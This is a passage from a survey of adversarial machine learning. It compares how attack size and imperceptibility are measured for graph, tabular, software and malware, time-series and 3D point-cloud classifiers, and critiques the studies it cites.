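Over-robustness distorts comparisons between models only under some attacks. With strong attacks, ordinary robustness scores ranked the models in much the same order as the corrected scores. With an attack that added random links to the other class, label propagation appeared to be the least robust method, but after correction for flipped classes it was the most robust at K = 0.5 and below. Gosch and colleagues also tested the degree constraint, using graphs that do follow a power law, and found that it made almost no difference to over-robustness.

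They also prove that, for a newly added node, robustness and accuracy don't conflict if robustness means following the Bayes classifier, because the Bayes classifier itself has both. The proof doesn't show that training can find such a model, or that an ordinary graph neural network is flexible enough to represent it.

### Attacks that try to keep the meaning

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, accept that neither a budget nor a graph statistic preserves a node's "primary semantics", their term for the information that determines its class. They look for this information in the list of numbers that a graph neural network's hidden layer computes for each node. They assume that each list is the sum of a part shared by all nodes in the same class and a part that varies from node to node.

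The attack first replaces a node's list with a weighted average of the lists for nodes of the same class. If two nodes have 2P + T₁ and 2P + T₂, where P is the shared part, their average is 2P + (T₁ + T₂)/2, so only the unshared part changes. The attack chooses the weights that maximize the model's error minus a penalty for moving too far from the original list. It then searches for edge changes, within a budget, that make the network compute lists close to the new ones.

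Yuan and colleagues report that this attack works better than earlier ones against defended models, and that a check using contextual stochastic block models found that it preserved the primary semantics. Like learned image metrics, the measure relies on a network of the kind under attack, and that network's hidden layer may not split cleanly into a shared part and a variable part. The final graph also only approximates the attack's target lists. The block-model check, where the class probabilities are known, is therefore better evidence of preserved semantics than the attack's construction.

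### What counts as the truth in a real network

Nobody knows the true class probabilities for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness there directly. They added links from a paper to papers on one other topic, again choosing those with similar features, until GCN's prediction changed. For papers that started with one link, the median number of added links was over ten. When GCN was trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, which is closer to common practice, the predictions for one-link papers stayed the same after more than 40 added links on average when those links went to the topic that was hardest to reach. The results were similar on three other citation networks.

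Label propagation again lowered the highest values and left accuracy about the same (86.7% against 87.1% on Cora-ML). This fits the pattern from the synthetic graphs, and real citation networks have just as many poorly connected nodes. If its links are genuine, a paper with one link to its own topic and ten to another seems unlikely to still belong to the first. But Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, and whether the synthetic results carry over to real graphs depends on how much real links reveal about a paper's topic once its words are known. At K = 5, where features alone are enough to classify almost every node, there is little over-robustness.

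Synthetic graphs also obscure the fact that editing a graph may not change a node's true label. The Bayes classifier assumes that the process used to generate the graph produced every edge, including those an attacker added. Unlike an image label, which describes the picture itself, a node's label usually describes something outside the graph. A fraudster who acquires a hundred honest-looking contacts is still a fraudster. Similarly, if someone inserts ten false citations into a database for a paper about neural networks, the paper is still about neural networks, and a model that ignores the false citations is right.

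In other cases, the added edges reflect a real change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links are then evidence that it has changed hands, but an over-robust model would still classify it as harmless. The distance between the original and changed graphs can't show whether the same ten edges are noise or evidence of a real change.

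The problem disappears only when a computer can work out the correct answer for the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues mention combinatorial optimisation, which includes tasks such as finding a shortest route through a network of cities. In such tasks, the attacker can make changes of any size as long as the new answer is known, and defining a mistake no longer requires similarity to the original.

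## Measuring similarity in tables, software, time series and 3D shapes

An attack on a lending model again needs some measure of similarity, because a computer can't work out the right decision on a loan application the way it can work out the shortest route between cities. Banks keep applications in tables, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact, such as income, age or marital status. A dishonest applicant wants to change a few entries so that the model approves the loan and a bank employee reading the form notices nothing odd.

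Because the columns have different units, researchers often rescale each one so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In this invented application, every value changes by 0.05 on that scale.

| Column | Range in the data | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 98 | 22 | 18 |
| Years in current job | 0 to 50 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Children | 0 to 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
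| Owns a home | 0 (no) or 1 (yes) | 0 | 0.05 |

The L∞ distance is only 0.05, but the new record describes an 18-year-old who started work at age 11.5 and has 1.5 children. Rounding fixes the last two rows but not the work history, because the values for age and work history are each acceptable on their own.

The values in some columns exactly determine the values in others. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where one column holds the number of bytes, another the number of connections and a third the bytes per connection. If 10 connections carry 2,000 bytes, the third column must be 200, and an attacker who changes one of the three must change another to match. An attacker can't change some other columns at all, such as a date of birth that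 the bank checks against a passport.

Categories cause a different problem, because switching between them can count as a larger change than moving a number across its whole range. A common encoding gives each employment type its own column, with a 1 for the type that applies and 0 for the rest. Switching from one type to another changes two of these columns by 1 each, an L2 distance of 1.41. If income is scaled from 0 to 1, moving an applicant from the lowest income in the data to the highest gives a distance of only 1. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that this imbalance forces attacks either to leave categories nearly untouched or to allow very large changes elsewhere.

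He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, suggest Gower's distance as an alternative. It divides each numerical difference by the column's range, counts a changed category as 1, and averages the results across columns. A new employment type counts as much as a move across the whole income range. But the formula still treats every column separately, so it wouldn't detect the impossible work history.

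### What an expert would check

A loan officer probably checks income more carefully than the number of pets. Ballet and colleagues build this into the distance by giving each column a weight vᵢ for how likely an expert is to examine it:

D(x, x′) = √Σ (vᵢ × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ))²

With weights of 0.9 for income and 0.1 for pets, a change of 0.05 in income counts as 0.045 and a change of 0.3 in pets counts as 0.03, so the larger change is assumed to be less noticeable. The weights here represent the reader's attention, while in Lowd and Meek's similar calculation for spam they represent the sender's costs.

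Ballet's group designed an attack, LowProFool, to keep this weighted distance small. They compared it on four credit datasets with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest ordinary L2 change. The last column gives the average weighted distance from an applicant to the most similar other applicant.

| Data | L2, DeepFool | L2, LowProFool | Weighted, DeepFool | Weighted, LowProFool | Nearest other applicant |
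|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.210 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.091 |
| Credit card default | 0.023 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Australian credit | 0.500 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.210 | 0.055 |
| Lending Club | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.062 |

LowProFool made larger changes than DeepFool but put them in columns with lower weights. It fooled the model on 86% to 97% of applications, compared with over 99% for DeepFool. Its weighted distances were lower, as expected, because it minimises that quantity and DeepFool doesn't. On the Australian data, its altered applications lie almost four times as far from the originals as the nearest other applicant does, so it is hard to call those changes "imperceptible".

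The weights are the weakest part of the evidence because no expert supplied them. Ballet and colleagues instead used the correlation between each column and the outcome. They also dropped every column with unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. A real loan officer might well ignore an applicant's number of pets unless it was unusually high.

### Four measures in one benchmark

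TabAttackBench doesn't rely on a single distance. It scores each attack on four properties, and a lower score is better on all of them:

- Sparsity is the number of columns that changed, or L0.
- Proximity is the L2 distance between the two records.
- Deviation is the size of the change relative to the usual patterns in the data.
- Sensitivity divides the change in each column by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change counts for more in a column where most people have nearly the same value.

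The formula for deviation is the Mahalanobis distance:

√((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ)

V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and which columns rise and fall together. Suppose age and years in the current job have a correlation of 0.8, and we measure both in standard deviations. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Lowering age by 1 and raising years in the job by 1 gives 3.16, because this change goes against the usual pattern. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. With two columns and a 5% cut-off, the benchmark's rule counts any distance above 2.45 as an outlier, so it would flag only the second change.

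As written, the formula measures the change to a record, not where it ends up, so a record that starts at the edge of the data could move outside it without being flagged.

To combine the four scores, He and colleagues transform each with ln(1 + score) and take a harmonic mean with equal weights. They chose this mean so that a poor result on any one property would have a noticeable effect, but it seems to do the reverse, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lowest values and low scores are good here. For example, an attack that scores 0.01 on one property and 0.6 on the other three has a harmonic mean of 0.04, which is much better than the 0.2 of an attack that scores 0.2 on all four.

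The benchmark ran five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. Three of the attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, limit the L∞ norm. The other two, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, keep the L2 norm small. The table shows results for Adult, a set of census records from which models predict people's income.

| | L∞ attacks | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
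|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | Mostly 0.64 to 1.96, at most 4.42 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Share of outliers | Close to 100% | 20% to 46% | 14% to 34% |

Across the datasets, the L∞ attacks fooled models most consistently but made the most conspicuous changes, and He's group judged DeepFool the best compromise. The comparison favours the L2 attacks because proximity is itself an L2 distance, and because the L∞ attacks had a standard budget of 0.3, nearly a third of each column's range, while DeepFool stops soon after the label changes. Some of the Carlini and Wagner attack's excellent scores also come from leaving inputs unchanged. Against a simple linear model on one dataset, it changed no columns and so had a distance of zero.

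The four measures also don't test whether a record is possible. Projected gradient descent changed about half of the categorical columns. Adult has eight categorical features, which the encoding spreads over 99 columns, and switching all eight features would change only 16 columns. If the benchmark's rate refers to the encoded columns, as its description suggests, the altered records can't describe anyone.

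### Staying close to the data

The *On-Manifold* study designs its attack to produce ordinary-looking records. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a record into 8 or 16 numbers and a second rebuilds a full record from them. The attack changes these numbers before the second network rebuilds the record. Because that network was trained on real records, it tends to produce combinations of values that occur in them, and it always outputs exactly one category for each categorical column.

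He and colleagues score attacks by their in-distribution success rate, which is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that aren't outliers. These results are for attacks on one standard neural network.

| Data | Fast gradient sign: success | In-distribution | Autoencoder attack: success | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | 94.6% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
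| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The German data has 1,000 records, too few to train the autoencoder well. Even without an attack, the autoencoder rebuilt only 74% of the categories correctly.

The study's outlier test uses the autoencoder's compressed numbers, which gives its own attack an advantage. Using a separate model to find the outliers would have been fairer. A record can also fit the data without being close to the original. On the Adult dataset, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 columns, and the result may describe an ordinary person for whom the new prediction is correct.

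Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) note in *CatBack* that there is still no accepted measure of imperceptibility for tables. Their attack plants a hidden trigger in the training data. They could test whether outlier detectors found the altered records (one popular detector caught none of 520), but not whether a person would. They suggest that a good measure should combine the similarity of each column with how well the changes preserve the relations between columns. These relations differ between datasets, so assessing them may require a specialist each time.

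### Does the program still work?

For software, the number of changed characters or bytes is almost useless as a measure of similarity. Renaming a variable from "total" to "sum" in 20 places takes 100 character edits but doesn't change what the program does, while replacing a single "<" with "<=" can break it. Similarly, a malware author can add megabytes of unused data to a file, but one wrong instruction can stop the payload from working.

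No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore count the original and altered programs as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a chosen set. The reliability of this check depends on the choice of tests, since a fault that none of them triggers will go unnoticed.

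The paper adds three more conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the program must look genuine to an analyst, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. One attack discussed in the paper alters source code to mislead software that guesses the code's author. Its designers surveyed developers to check that the altered code still looked as if a person had written it, and they did not change tabs and spaces because those are trivial to alter.

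A malware detector usually examines a set of features extracted from a program. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, turns each app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Attacks in *feature space* change this list, while attacks in *problem space* change the app itself. An attacker who finds a list that fools the detector may be unable to build an app that produces it.

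Write x for the original features, δ for the change the attacker wants and η for the side effects of making it in a real app. The detector then receives

x + δ + η

An attacker might want to add one function call that is typical of harmless apps. A working call also needs parameters and imported code, which might switch on six more features and make the L0 distance 7 instead of 1. These side effects, written η, can help or hurt the attack. For images, η is zero because an attacker can change any pixel without changing the others.

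Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. It places each piece behind a condition that is always false but hard for analysis tools to recognise as false. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. The researchers also installed and started each altered app on an emulator.

Pierazzi's group trained and tested the detectors on about 170,000 apps. Excluding apps on which their code-copying tool crashed, the attack always succeeded against both DREBIN and a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features. Evading the hardened version did take more feature changes, but the finished apps had much the same general statistics for both detectors. They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with Lp norms overestimates the hardened detector's robustness. Once a tool can transplant code automatically,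 adding fifty extra features may take the attacker little more effort than adding five.

### Training on impossible examples

Realistic attacks are slow to run. In the 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack called AIMED took 45 seconds to alter one Windows malware file and check in an isolated environment that it still worked. Projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds to alter the features. If training on the faster, unrealistic examples protected a model against the realistic ones, defenders could ignore the constraints.

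The researchers tested this in three areas, including text and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). For text, the unrealistic attack inserted typing errors and the realistic one was TextFooler. For botnets, the realistic attack kept related traffic columns consistent. The table shows each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Model's extra training | Film reviews | Botnet traffic (Neris data) | Windows malware |
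|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 0% | 76.3% |
| Unrealistic examples | 9.3% | 100% | 76.8% |
| Realistic examples | 17.7% | 100% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnets, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic malware examples made no difference. Another malware attack satisfied every rule the researchers had written for the features, but training on its examples didn't help either (75.8%).

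Dyrmishi's group explains the pattern by the direction of the changes. The cosine similarity between the perturbations that realistic and unrealistic attacks made to the same inputs was about 0.9 or higher for text and botnets but only 0.39 for malware. In the Neris data, both botnet attacks relied mainly on the same column, the bytes sent from one port. None of the unrealistic botnet examples obeyed the rules of network traffic, so an impossible record can still be a useful training example if it exposes the same weakness as a possible one.

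Three areas are little evidence for a general rule. The text result also depends on counting TextFooler as realistic, although readers in other studies were suspicious of more than half of its texts.

### Delays in time series

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a heart trace or the hourly load on a power grid. L2 compares the two series moment by moment, so a slight delay can look like a large change. Dynamic time warping allows for delays by pairing each value with one or more values in the other series, keeping both in order and skipping none. The distance is the total difference for the cheapest pairing. If W(i, j) is the lowest cost of pairing the first i values of x with the first j values of x′, then

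W(i, j) = |xᵢ − x′ⱼ| + the smallest of W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1) and W(i−1, j−1)

A computer calculates these costs from the start of both series, and the last cost is the distance. Here are three altered versions of the series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0.

| Change | New series | L2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak comes one step late | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 7.07 | 0 |
| Peak disappears | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak lasts three times as long | 0, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 7.07 | 0 |

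Under L2 distance, a series with no peak is closer to the original than one with a late peak. Dynamic time warping corrects this by pairing the two peaks, both with a value of 5, and matching one of the surrounding zeros twice. However, it also gives a distance of zero when the peak lasts three times as long, even though a widened beat in a heart trace can be a symptom. Limiting each pairing to neighbouring time steps would rule out long delays but still allow this widening.

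*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) argues that L2 perturbations can turn a signal into one that belongs to another class. Its attack instead limits the dynamic time warping distance from the original signal. This finds adversarial examples that an L2 limit would exclude, including some that may fool models trained against L2 attacks. But fooling a classifier doesn't show that the altered signals still belong to their original classes.

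### Clouds of points

Laser scanners record a 3D object as a point cloud, a list of positions on its surface. The order of the list means nothing, and an attacker may add or remove points, so there may be no matching point to subtract. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) therefore uses two distances that work with clouds of different sizes. Both start by finding, for each point in one cloud, the distance to the nearest point in the other:

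- Chamfer distance = the average of these nearest distances
- Hausdorff distance = the largest of them

Suppose a scan of a chair has 1,000 points and the chair is about one unit high. The table gives distances from the altered point cloud to the original.

| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.5 away from the chair | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Every point moves outwards by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
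| All the points on one leg disappear | 0 | 0 |

Chamfer distance barely changes when there is a single stray point, a weakness Zhang et al. (2024) also note in *Eidos*. Hausdorff distance does reflect the stray point, but it depends only on the farthest point, so it would be the same if a hundred points had moved that far. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) adds a count of the points that lie further than a set distance from the surface.

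The missing leg doesn't increase either distance, because every remaining point is still where it was. Measuring from the original to the altered cloud would reveal the gap. *Minimal Adversarial Examples* measures in both directions and keeps the larger result, but *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) measures only from the altered cloud. The latter also squares the distances, which can reverse which alteration scores as larger. After squaring, the stray point has a Chamfer distance of 0.00025 and the swollen chair 0.0001, so scores from the two papers aren't interchangeable.

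Chamfer distance stays small when points slide along the surface, since they usually land near another original point. For this reason, *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) prefers it to Lp norms, which penalise a slide as much as a move of the same length away from the object.

People judge a solid object partly by its shading and texture, which a point cloud lacks. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) argues that earlier attacks largely overlooked how people perceive surfaces. If half the points on the chair move outwards by 0.01 and the other half inwards, both distances stay at about 0.01, as they do for the evenly swollen chair, but the smooth seat becomes rough. Zhang et al. also describe a measure of the geometry around each point, which can detect such roughness.
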